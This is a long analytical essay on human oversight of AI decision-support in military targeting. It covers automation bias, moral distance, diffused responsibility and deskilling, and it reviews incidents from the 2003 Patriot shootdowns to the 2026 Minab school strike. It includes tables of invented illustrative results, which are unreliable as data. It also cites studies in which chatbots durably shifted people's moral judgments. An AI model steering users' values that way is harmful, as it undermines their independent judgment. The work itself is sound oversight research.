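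It would be safer to assign the aid to officers at random. Researchers could save money by giving every officer the aid on a random half of her files, but she would then judge the other half as someone who uses the aid every day. Wang and Baiocchi calculate that if a tool is right 95% of the time and constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, a long trial of this cheaper kind would understate the tool's effect on correct decisions by about nine points. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm.

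Their own proposal is a "stepped double wedge", in which some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start using it at staggered dates and others stop at staggered dates. Armies usually introduce equipment gradually, so they could draw lots to decide who gets it when. The officers who stop also help to answer a question left over from the colonoscopy studies. If their unaided errors fall back to normal within a few weeks, they had probably got into the habit of waiting for advice rather than lost the skill.

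The design needs many participants. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate a tool's overall effect more accurately than the simpler design when the bias grew strongly, and more than about 3,700 when it grew weakly. The design also assumes that participants do not influence one another. Officers who share a command post plainly do, so the researchers would have to randomize whole command posts. With 400 officers in 20 posts, the estimates would then be much less precise than the earlier standard errors imply.

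Staff turnover can raise a unit's error rate even if no individual gets worse. Suppose half of the 200 users wrongly approve 4% of strikes and the other half 16%, for an average of 10%. If 60 of the more careful officers leave and are replaced by 60 recruits who err 25% of the time, the unit's rate rises to about 16%. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, for which they surveyed people at a German institute three times in six months about how they solved problems with AI. Their samples had 21, 36 and 23 people, some of whom joined or left between surveys, and they had no comparison group, so they rightly decline to draw causal conclusions. The army's researchers should follow the same officers, including those who change jobs, and report the month 0 scores of those who leave.

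The rules may also change during the study. If in month 12 headquarters raises the number of civilian deaths it will accept, but only for the users' units, those officers will approve more strikes whether or not their judgment has changed. The researchers could print a fixed set of rules on every test and ask, for each file, whether the officer's current orders allow the strike and whether the printed rules do. An officer who has become more permissive only on the first question is following her new orders and has not lost her skill.

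### Strikes on which experts disagree

All of this assumes that somebody knows which strikes are wrongful. Judging this is fairly easy when the software has picked the wrong house, but much harder when the commander really is inside with several children and the legal question is whether the children's deaths would be excessive in relation to the military gain.

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how reliably people make this judgment. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians was acceptable. Neither the experts nor the officers converged on an answer. An army that scored its officers against one expert's answers would therefore be partly measuring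 whether they shared that expert's values.

De Wijze and colleagues did not rely on agreement alone, however. They also looked at *sensitivity*, whether people's answers respond to the facts that matter, and *robustness*, whether they resist the ones that don't. The experts and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the public. Both measures work without a correct answer. The researchers could write pairs of files that differ only in whether the strike would probably kill two civilians or twelve, and give each officer one file from each pair:

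| Group (invented results) | Approve with two deaths | Approve with twelve deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Month 24, more permissive | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Month 24, less sensitive | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The officers in the second row accept more deaths than before, but the number still matters to them as much as it did. The officers in the last row hardly distinguish two deaths from twelve. That is a loss on almost any moral view, and we can recognize it without deciding how many deaths are too many.

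More permissive officers may have adopted the machine's values, and there is some evidence that this can happen quickly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone, then discuss them a week later with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants moved towards their chatbot's outlook, and most of the shift remained when they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later. Practice with the dilemmas can't explain the shift, because the two groups moved in different directions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people had short conversations with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Their judgments became stricter or more lenient, depending on which it argued for, and the changes were larger two weeks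 later.

Both experiments used chatbots that gave arguments, whereas targeting software may give only a score. Still, an officer who has read thousands of recommendations from a system that gives little weight to civilian deaths might come to give them little weight herself. Critics could reasonably find that as alarming as deskilling, but it is a different problem, and more practice would not necessarily correct it.

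Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the experts' disagreement that armies should look at the process that leads to a decision. A test could do the same by asking officers to write down what matters in a file before they decide. The researchers would then see whether an officer had missed the children or had seen them and given them little weight. A later paper, *In Bello Proportionality*, goes further and suggests understanding the whole principle of proportionality through virtue ethics, which would bring it close to Vallor's idea of moral skill.

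A general test of moral competence would be cheaper, but it might miss the judgments that only an officer's job requires. It would also need a comparison group, because moral competence can fall for reasons unrelated to automation. *Principle-based structured case discussions* (2017) mentions findings that medical students' moral competence falls over the course of medical school. If a medical school had introduced an AI tool in the first year, it could easily have attributed that decline to the tool.

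Even a well-designed test may not predict what officers do in war. *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking*, which draws on research in the Canadian forces, objects that models of moral decision-making ignore stress and strong bodily states such as fear. Stress is hard to reproduce safely. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) had 79 American soldiers tell friend from enemy by camouflage, sometimes with an electric shock for each mistake. The threat of shock raised the soldiers' physiological arousal and affected how long they took to decide. It did not change how well they told friend from enemy or their decision threshold, and they did not report feeling more anxious.

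An unaided test can show that an officer still has the skill, but not that she will use it, because some people do what they know to be wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recall Alexander Blackman, a British marine who shot a gravely wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and then told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. He would presumably have given the right answer in a written test.

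### Whether one problem causes another

Dobos and colleagues suggest that deference erodes skill and that lost skill then forces more deference. The worked study is consistent with the first link but doesn't establish it, because users lost skill while they had the aid but deference may not have been the cause. Researchers could test each link by interfering with it.

To test whether deferring to the software erodes officers' skill, the researchers could require a random half of its users to record their own decision and a reason before seeing its recommendation. Suppose that after two years these officers wrongly approve 13% of strikes when working unaided, while the other users wrongly approve 19%. Lost practice would account for up to six of the eight points. It might account for fewer, because writing down a reason could also make officers more attentive in general. In the experiment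 by Maier and colleagues, messages that discouraged people from asking for complete answers brought their unaided scores close to, but not above, those of people who had never had the AI.

The researchers should also record how long officers study a file before looking at the recommendation, because an officer who works out her own answer and then accepts the software's is still practising. The equivalent measure predicted progress in the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues.

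To test the reverse link, whether lost skill increases deference, the researchers could retrain a random half of the deskilled users without the software until they again wrongly approve only 10% of strikes, and then give them wrong advice. If the advice now adds six points to their rate of wrongful approvals instead of 12, their lack of skill had been increasing their deference.

The main result counts somewhat against this link, since the users' skill fell while the effect of wrong advice stayed at 12 percentage points. But the effect grew slightly when measured as a share of refusals. At month 0, officers working alone refused 90% of the wrongful strikes, and wrong advice reversed 13% of those refusals (12 of 90). At month 24, the users refused only 81%, and wrong advice reversed 15% of those refusals (12 of 81). The researchers should choose one scale before they see the results, so that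 they can't pick whichever gives the answer they prefer.

Distance and shared responsibility could feed into the same loop. An officer who cares little about the people in a house, or who assumes that the analyst has checked, has less reason to open the footage and so gets less practice in judging it. The simplest test for such links is to combine the conditions. If wrong advice and an abstract display work independently, an officer facing both should wrongly approve about 10 + 12 + 6 = 28% of strikes. A result of 36% would mean that each strengthens the other's effect. The researchers could also repeat the wrong advice and tell half of the officers that they alone will answer for the outcome. If wrong advice then adds eight points instead of 12 for those officers, a third of what looked like trust in the machine came from feeling that they shared responsibility with it.

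Feedback is harder to interpret because it may both teach officers and revive their concern. The researchers could tell one group nothing about past strikes, tell a second group only which strikes had been mistakes, and also tell a third group who had died in those mistaken strikes. If the second group did better than the first, the improvement would come mainly from learning. If the third group did better still, mainly by demanding more evidence before approving a strike, that would suggest that knowing who had died had revived the officers' concern.

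Testing officers every six months would show whether deference rises before skill falls. The order alone would not prove that one caused the other, because a growing workload might make officers defer within weeks and wear down their judgment more slowly.

### Why responsibility needs a separate audit

Shared sign-off added five points to the rate of wrongful approvals. This suggests that officers take less care when others will sign too, but it doesn't show who should answer for the extra strikes, because that depends on each officer's duties. An officer who takes less care has failed in her duty if her army orders every signatory to watch the footage, but perhaps not if it gives that task to the analyst alone. The rate could rise by the same five points in either army.

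To find out who is answerable, reviewers would have to examine individual cases. They could draw 100 wrongful approvals from exercises or operations and collect the orders, screen logs and software test results for each one. They should not learn how many people died until they have finished, because a terrible outcome can make an ordinary decision look reckless. An invented audit might find:

| Finding | Cases |
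|---|---|
| The officer had a duty to check, and the time and access to do it | 45 |
| A commander's quota left no time to check | 30 |
| An analyst or developer knew of the fault and did not report it | 10 |
| Everyone did what they reasonably could | 3 |
| The records are too poor to tell | 12 |

Only the three cases in the fourth row are candidates for a responsibility gap. The 12 in the last row might contain more.

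The audit and the experiment can lead to different conclusions. Even if the army eliminated the five-point effect by having each officer sign alone, the commander's quota would still produce its 30 cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying the effects of orders from above in team-based laboratory experiments. These could measure how many wrongful approvals a quota causes, but they could not determine whether the commander was entitled to set it.

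## Reading real incidents for signs of each problem

Nobody appears to have run an unaided test after any of the incidents below, and some of the most useful records remain secret. An investigator can still ask five questions about each incident: what the machine displayed, what else the operator could see, what orders required, who held authority, and what is known about the operator's earlier skill. In the tables, a finding is *shown* if an official inquiry established it or nobody seriously disputes it, *suggested* if it rests on testimony, anonymous sources or inference, and *unknown* otherwise.

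### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry investigated the Tornado shootdown, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war.

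| Question | Finding for the Tornado | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine displayed | A symbol for a missile homing in on the battery's radar | Shown |
| What else the crew could see | No reply to their electronic query for friendly aircraft, and no full picture of the airspace, because some of their communications equipment had not arrived | Shown |
| What orders required | They could fire at such a missile in self-defence, and had about a minute to decide | Shown |
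| Who held authority | The battery's crew | Shown |
| Earlier skill | Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms | Shown for the training, unknown for their ability |

Without the machine's wrong classification, the crew would have had no reason to fire. But most of the evidence available to them supported it, and the board thought that the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably failed. This is a weak example of automation bias because the crew had little evidence of the mistake.

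The board found other causes. Engineers had programmed Patriot to recognise radar-homing missiles from all over the world, so its criteria were broader than the Iraqi threat required, and a Tornado returning to base could meet them. Crews had also learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. A crew that follows this training may be relying on the machine too much, but the people who designed the training share the fault. Time pressure also mattered. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed and the system would have reclassified it, but a crew that believes a missile is a minute away has good reason not to wait.

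Whether the trust was warranted depends partly on how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, amid about 41,000 coalition sorties. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Even with that low error rate, nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong, so they would still have needed checking.

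The F/A-18 case involves even less deference. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that a false missile track appeared and a headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so it launched as soon as they were ready. If his account is right, people lost track of which mode the battery was in, and nobody accepted a recommendation to fire.

Moral distance is unlikely to explain either shootdown, since the crews had no reason to care little about allied pilots. Neither incident is evidence about moral skill, because nobody needed to weigh whether killing a friendly pilot was justified. The crews may, however, have failed to acquire a technical skill. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, criticised both the crews' unquestioning trust in the system and their training, which consisted largely of drills. This explanation is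 tentative without a comparison with crews trained differently.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian transponder code. Aegis did not label it an airliner, so the crew had to work out what the data meant. Kahn and colleagues instead treat the incident as one in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

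| Question | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine displayed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Shown |
| What else the crew could see | A reading of a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft | Shown for the reading, suggested for its source |
| What orders required | A captain could fire in self-defence, before any attack, at an aircraft that showed hostile intent | Shown |
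| Who held authority | The captain, who told his superior what he intended and received his agreement | Shown |
| Earlier skill | How well this crew judged similar contacts in calmer conditions | Unknown |

Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. The altitude appeared only as digits on a small readout, not on the large displays. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to fit the data to what they expected. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations of the shootdown, including one by *Newsweek*, blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

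The crew plainly did not do whatever its computer recommended, and paying closer attention to the computer would probably have saved the airliner. Nor is this a clear case of algorithm aversion, because the crew seem to have been more mistaken about what the altitude reading was than distrustful of it. They did trust the military code, which probably appeared because an operator had left his equipment querying the area around the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft. The crew therefore gave too little weight to one machine reading and too much to another, and general advice to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would have corrected only one of the two errors.

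The frigate USS Sides, which was nearby, provides a rough comparison. Its captain followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, so the evidence was usable, at least for someone who was not in the middle of a gun battle.

Indifference does not fit well, because the captain of the Vincennes had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles but waited until it was about ten miles away. Diffusion of responsibility is possible. Several people heard that the aircraft was descending, and each may have assumed that a colleague had read the digits, though the investigation does not establish this.

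### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. He had earlier described the Gospel, which recommended buildings and other structures as targets. In a passage that Güneysu quotes, one source recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male.

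The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine independently whether each target was lawful.

| Question | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine displayed | Names of suspected members of armed groups, of which about 10% were wrong | Suggested; the military disputes that Lavender identified targets |
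| What else the officers could see | The raw intelligence behind each name, though how easily they could reach it is unclear | Suggested |
| What orders required | Abraham's sources describe approval to adopt the lists without a thorough check; the military describes a duty to verify | Disputed |
| Who held authority | Commanders, who set the level of confidence a name needed and the number of civilian deaths they would accept | Suggested |
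| Earlier skill | How well these officers judged targets before they used Lavender | Unknown |

The twenty seconds were for checking that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list was a sign that the system had made a mistake. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that, but it is not enough to discover that a man has been given a fighter's old phone. Officers who used the time this way would have missed most errors, however carefully they worked.

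Four different accounts of those officers fit the same testimony:

- *Deference.* They could have read the intelligence, had time to do so, and left it unread because they trusted the list more than its accuracy warranted.
- *Obedience to policy.* They would have read it, but their commanders had told them that the list was good enough and expected a great many approvals.
- *Moral distance.* They knew that some names were wrong, and that families would be at home when the bombs fell, but people who appeared as entries on a list mattered little to them.
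- *Diffusion of responsibility.* They assumed that whoever had built the list, or whoever estimated the civilian deaths, had already done the checking.

The testimony gives some support to the second. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found roughly 90% correct, after which the army approved the lists for general use. If so, the army measured the error rate and accepted it, which is not automation bias.

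Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote that cites later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They write that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The second claim is plausible, but it does not refute the early accounts, because commanders can set a threshold and officers can then spend twenty seconds on each name that passes it.

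A change in the confidence threshold can also look like a change in the officers' judgment. Suppose the officers approve every name that passes. If commanders lower the threshold so that 20% of those names are wrong instead of 10%, the share of approvals that are wrong doubles, even though the officers' judgment hasn't changed.

Screen logs from the weeks around the general approval could help distinguish some of these explanations. The order would be the most likely cause if officers had been reading the intelligence for ten minutes on each name and stopped the day the approval arrived, but not if they had been spending twenty seconds all along. The Israeli military has not published such logs, so for outsiders, deference by individual officers remains possible but unproven.

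### Whether Gaza shows early deskilling

Güneysu goes further and finds that the evidence from Gaza justifies speaking of "embryonical samples of moral deskilling" among Israeli soldiers. The word *embryonical* makes the claim modest, but the claim must still meet the same four requirements as any other deskilling claim.

Güneysu's evidence of misconduct largely concerns soldiers on the ground, who ridiculed dead and grieving civilians and in one case filmed the demolition of a building as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter. The evidence of automation comes from intelligence officers who approved targets. Güneysu does not show that the two groups overlap. Lavender has not taken over the decision of a soldier who blows up a building by hand, so it is hard to identify what practice he is supposed to have lost.

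There is also no baseline for how well the army's members could judge before the war. Güneysu quotes the scholar Chris Gray, who writes that Israel used to go to some lengths to limit civilian casualties but, since 7 October 2023, will destroy an apartment block to kill one low-level fighter. This compares only what the army did before and after that date. The speed of the change also counts against deskilling as the main cause, because experienced officers do not usually lose an ability in a few weeks, while a new order or anger can change their conduct immediately. Gray attributes the change to the "targeting permission" of the Gospel and other software, but software can only propose a building, and commanders decide how many civilian deaths to accept in destroying it.

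Güneysu himself supplies most of the rival explanations. He describes a society in which violence has become normal, soldiers who see Palestinians as threatening and inferior, and crowd-control rules that the army had toughened before the war, following attacks on its personnel. Any of these could produce both the mockery and the quick approvals in people whose moral judgment was intact. He accepts that further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation came from AI systems.

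He also reports Gray's view that the army's AI programs were not militarily effective and served as cover for wanton destruction. This view is hard to reconcile with his own argument, because officers who use software as cover know what they want to destroy before they consult it, and have not stopped thinking because they trust it too much.

Güneysu's other case study comes close to providing a comparison group. In "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, American drone crews attacked people whose behaviour matched a pattern, often without knowing who they were. Pattern-recognition software helped pick out the targets, but a pilot made the final decision and several other people usually watched the same footage. The crews still hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings. Güneysu concludes that more autonomous weapons will do worse. But his example also shows that people who still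 make the decisions can kill civilians because of how those civilians look from above. This makes it harder to blame similar killings in Gaza on the loss of practice.

None of this shows that the soldiers kept their moral skills. Some intelligence officers may well have been worse at judging targets by the end of the war than at the start. The published evidence cannot show whether they were, because nobody has tested them without the software.

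### The school in Minab, 2026

The United States used AI on a much larger scale in its war with Iran. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Much of the work went through the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. On the first day, 28 February 2026, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while other counts reach 175 or more.

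The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published nothing. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In late November, O'Connor found that the results were still secret.

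The most official public findings therefore come from a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. It rejected the possibility that a missile had gone astray or that the damage had spread from an attack on a nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The US government dismissed the report.

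If the mission is right, somebody put that building on a target list or left it there. The finding does not establish whether they knew it was a school or whether software had any part in the choice.

| Question | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine displayed | Whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or merely passed it on | Unknown |
| What else the reviewers could see | An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed | Suggested |
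| What orders required | What the rules said about rechecking old targets | Unknown |
| Who held authority | Central Command kept the list of targets in Iran; who approved this one is not public | Suggested for the list, unknown for the approval |
| Earlier skill | How well the reviewers judged targets before Maven, or without it | Unknown |

The account of the note comes from a *Los Angeles Times* article summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It names two central failures, the missed note and computer systems that did not exchange information. O'Connor lists outdated intelligence, *ignored* warnings and over-reliance on AI as the causes that media reports have given. It matters whether the warning was missed or ignored. If the note never reached the people who reviewed the target, they cannot have deferred to the machine in spite of contrary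 evidence, because they had none. Their position would resemble Talbert's triage trap, except that nothing public shows that an AI system did the filtering, and two databases that don't communicate can hide a note without any AI. If the reviewers did read a warning and went ahead, they may have deferred to the machine, acted in haste, been indifferent or believed that somebody else had dealt with it.

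Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* offers a rival account, based on interviews with former military leaders. They believe the Guard compound in Minab was a "deliberate target", selected in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. On this account AI played little part, since the military mostly uses it to find unknown or moving targets. However, the former leaders were describing how the United States normally picks such targets, which does not establish that anybody followed the procedure in this case.

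The pace of the bombing does not show which of these accounts is right. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks operators had very little time to review each target. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If five teams had reviewed 1,000 targets around the clock that day, they would have had about seven minutes for each, but 50 teams would have had 72 minutes. These figures would not apply if staff had reviewed most of the targets months earlier. Without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and when, we cannot work out from the number of strikes how long anybody looked at the school.

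Similar mistakes happened before Maven was in wide use. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. That history makes an institutional failure plausible in Minab, though it does not rule out that AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error if it copies what the military already does. Treating an old record of a military building as current is such an assumption. Each later reviewer may have supposed that an earlier one had confirmed the record, which would be diffusion of responsibility. The investigators'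 interviews are the most likely place to find out, but they remain unpublished.

There is only a hint of evidence on deskilling, and it concerns practice. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, using 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. If other units made similar cuts, far fewer officers now learn targeting by doing it. The 20 who remain might get more practice than their predecessors, or they might mostly approve what the system shows them.

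## Choosing remedies and checking their side effects

Suppose the officer's army wants to prevent another strike like the one on the house. If she didn't open the footage because she trusted the software too much, requiring her to judge each file before she sees the recommendation could help. That would achieve little if the general still expects 400 decisions a shift, and nothing if she no longer knows how to weigh the children's deaths. A remedy for one of the four problems can also make another worse, so an army should measure other effects as well as the error it hopes to reduce.

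### Remedies for deference

The most direct remedy is to have the officer record her own decision before she sees the advice. The West Point cadets had to do this, and they rarely switched to wrong advice. But no group in that experiment saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order helped.

Talbert proposes a milder version, in which the system shows its recommendation but hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. This is meant to keep the score from anchoring that judgment, but the recommendation can anchor it too. Hiding the recommendation as well would be difficult, because only targets above a certain score reach the officer, and she can infer the recommendation from the arrival of a file. To prevent this, the army would have to mix in some files that the software had scored too low to forward.

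*Calibration training* teaches operators how often a system fails, and in what conditions, so that their trust matches its record. General warnings that software makes mistakes could make operators trust it too little. Many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting the labels after the first error they noticed, and a course that showed officers mostly failures might teach them to reject good advice. Trainers should present errors at roughly their real rate and explain what kinds to expect, such as those caused by phones that have changed hands. The training has worked if officers override wrong advice more often than before without also overriding right advice more often.

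What officers have to answer for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and others (2000) in which accountability reduced commission and omission errors only when people were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. They also cite earlier researchers who were sceptical of the benefit. An army that judges officers by the number of files they clear holds them accountable, but not in a way that would encourage them to open the footage.

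Displaying the software's confidence in each case could help, since automation bias tends to be stronger without it. This is compatible with Talbert's proposal if the confidence score appears after the first judgment. But an officer who sees a score of 94% still doesn't know what to check. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer "defeaters", signals built into a system to alert people to possible flaws in its output. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind a recommendation. In the command post, it might be a warning that nobody has heard the commander's voice on this phone for three weeks. A *rebutting* defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as the footage in which nobody resembles him.

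Too many such signals could overload the officer, or she might learn to click past them. They could also create new omission errors. She already took the absence of a warning about civilians to mean that no civilians were present, and if the software usually flagged its own weaknesses, she would find it more reassuring when no flag appeared. A test of defeaters should therefore include mistakes that the system fails to flag.

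Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend "Reflection Machines", which prompt users with questions instead of giving answers. One question for the officer might be who else could be carrying the phone. They argue that people are less likely to defer to such a tool because it makes no factual claims. That is plausible, but if the questions were always about the phone and never about the children, they could still narrow what she thinks about. They concede that the method requires some spare time, that answering can become a routine, and that a user and a chatbot may gradually adapt to each other until the questions become less effective.

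Explanations are a less reliable remedy. More detail removed the aversion in the Israeli experiments, but people who are less averse to advice may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting incorrect suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. If an army judged explanations by how many officers accepted the software's advice, it could count the acceptance of wrong advice as a success.

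One simple change is to make questioning a target as easy as approving it. Talbert warns that if questioning takes five clicks and approval takes one, approval becomes the default. But none of these measures helps when the software has removed the important evidence from the file. For those cases, he wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show alternative targets, competing interpretations or its own uncertainty.

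### Remedies for distance

If the officer cares too little about the people in the house, the army can show her who they are. The file could give their names and ages and open with the footage instead of a target number. The ladybird experiment suggested that pictures alone may not be enough. An officer also can't get to know a family in a minute the way drone crews get to know their targets.

Vallor suggests using AI to give soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield. The software that found the house could report that four children eat supper there every evening. This would make the children harder to overlook and might make the officer care more about them. But if the software always points out the children, she gets less practice noticing them herself, so a display that reduces moral distance could contribute to deskilling. The army could have her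 list what matters in the footage before the software adds its own list.

Vivid displays may also add to the moral injury that Colon Rivera and colleagues found among people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. An army might reduce this conflict by showing the officer footage of the family before she decides, when she can still spare them. After a strike, when footage can no longer help save them, she could receive a written report of what happened and choose whether to see more. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement, and an army that tried it would have to track moral injury along with wrongful approvals.

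Pictures also bias the officer towards the people shown in them, so she may give less thought to a neighbour behind a wall, or to the people the commander will attack next week if he survives. The display has helped if she refuses more wrongful strikes and still approves the justified ones. If she refuses more of both, it has only made her more reluctant to approve strikes.

Slower approval gives her more time to act on any concern she has, but making her wait two minutes in front of a target number won't make her care about the family. Delay can also lead to deaths. If the commander leaves an empty road while she waits, the next opportunity to strike him may be at home. Talbert would keep deliberate pauses for planned strikes and relax them for missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether people survive.

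### Remedies for responsibility

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that a specific person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would make it harder for the officer to assume that the analyst or the legal adviser was responsible. It could also make her a moral crumple zone, accountable for 400 strikes a shift under a quota for which no one is accountable.

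The army could avoid this by recording who made each decision that affected the strike. The general would sign for the quota and for the score a target needs to be sent forward, the developer for the test results, and the officer for approving this house as a target. The officer's signature would then cover only what she had the time, information and authority to decide.

She also needs real power to refuse. In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said, of automated decisions in general, that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not make human involvement meaningful. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that a reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

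Refusal rates give some indication of whether an officer has real power to refuse a recommendation, which a button marked "refuse" does not prove. If the software makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 5% are wrong, careful officers should refuse several hundred. A unit that refused only three probably wasn't checking, wasn't free to refuse, or lacked the evidence to spot the errors. The army should also record how often commanders overruled refusals and whether the officers who refused later missed promotion.

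Talbert suggests that the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike. A second person can catch the first one's mistakes, but sharing the decision may also diffuse responsibility. Suppose one officer working alone misses 20% of wrongful strikes. If a second, equally careful officer checks independently, the two together miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because of the other, so that the first misses 40% and the second misses 60% of what gets through, together they miss 24%, which is more than one careful officer would miss alone.

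An inquiry needs orders and screen logs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep readable traces of their reasoning. These could help investigators find a fault, but they may not accurately show what produced the recommendation. Talbert would have the decision-maker write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria at that moment, and pause if she can't. These sentences make a useful record unless officers paste in the same one each time.

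Liability could give commanders and designers a reason to fix problems that the officer can't, but it could also discourage them from looking for problems. If a bad test result exposes a company to lawsuits but skipping the test doesn't, the company will be tempted to test less. The law should therefore also penalise failing to test and hiding test results.

### Remedies for deskilling

To keep her skill, the officer needs to make decisions regularly without the software's advice and get feedback on them. Suppose the army withholds the advice on 5% of her 400 files and gives her five minutes for each. Those 20 files take 100 minutes, which leaves 380 minutes of an eight-hour shift for the other 380 files. Unless the general lowers the quota, she has to check each of those in 60 seconds instead of 72.

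Practising on live strikes could also kill people who would have lived if the officer had used the software. The army can limit that risk by having her record her own decision before seeing the software's, then sending any disagreement to a colleague. This would address both deference and deskilling. For harder cases, she could practise on old files whose outcomes are known.

Those outcomes will be incomplete. Investigators may find that a strike killed the wrong people, but it is much harder to learn that a strike she refused would have been justified. If she hears only about her wrongful approvals, she may refuse more strikes of every kind without getting better at telling justified ones from unjustified ones. The practice files should therefore include justified strikes that other officers wrongly refused.

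Vallor suggests that AI could give soldiers feedback on how well their habits match norms such as restraint. For example, the feedback might show the officer that she spends half as long on files from one district as on the rest. Maier and colleagues' experiment with fraction exercises offers some indirect support. Among people who had asked the AI for a complete answer, those who received messages about their use of it asked for another on the next exercise 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those who received none. The effect on later unaided scores was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval ranging from slightly lower odds of a right answer to more than double the odds.

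The same experiment tested a points system. Participants earned ten points for a correct answer without help and one point if they had asked for the complete solution. People in the points system used the AI less, but this did not improve their unaided scores. Rewarding officers for consulting the software less might therefore reduce its benefits without preserving their skill.

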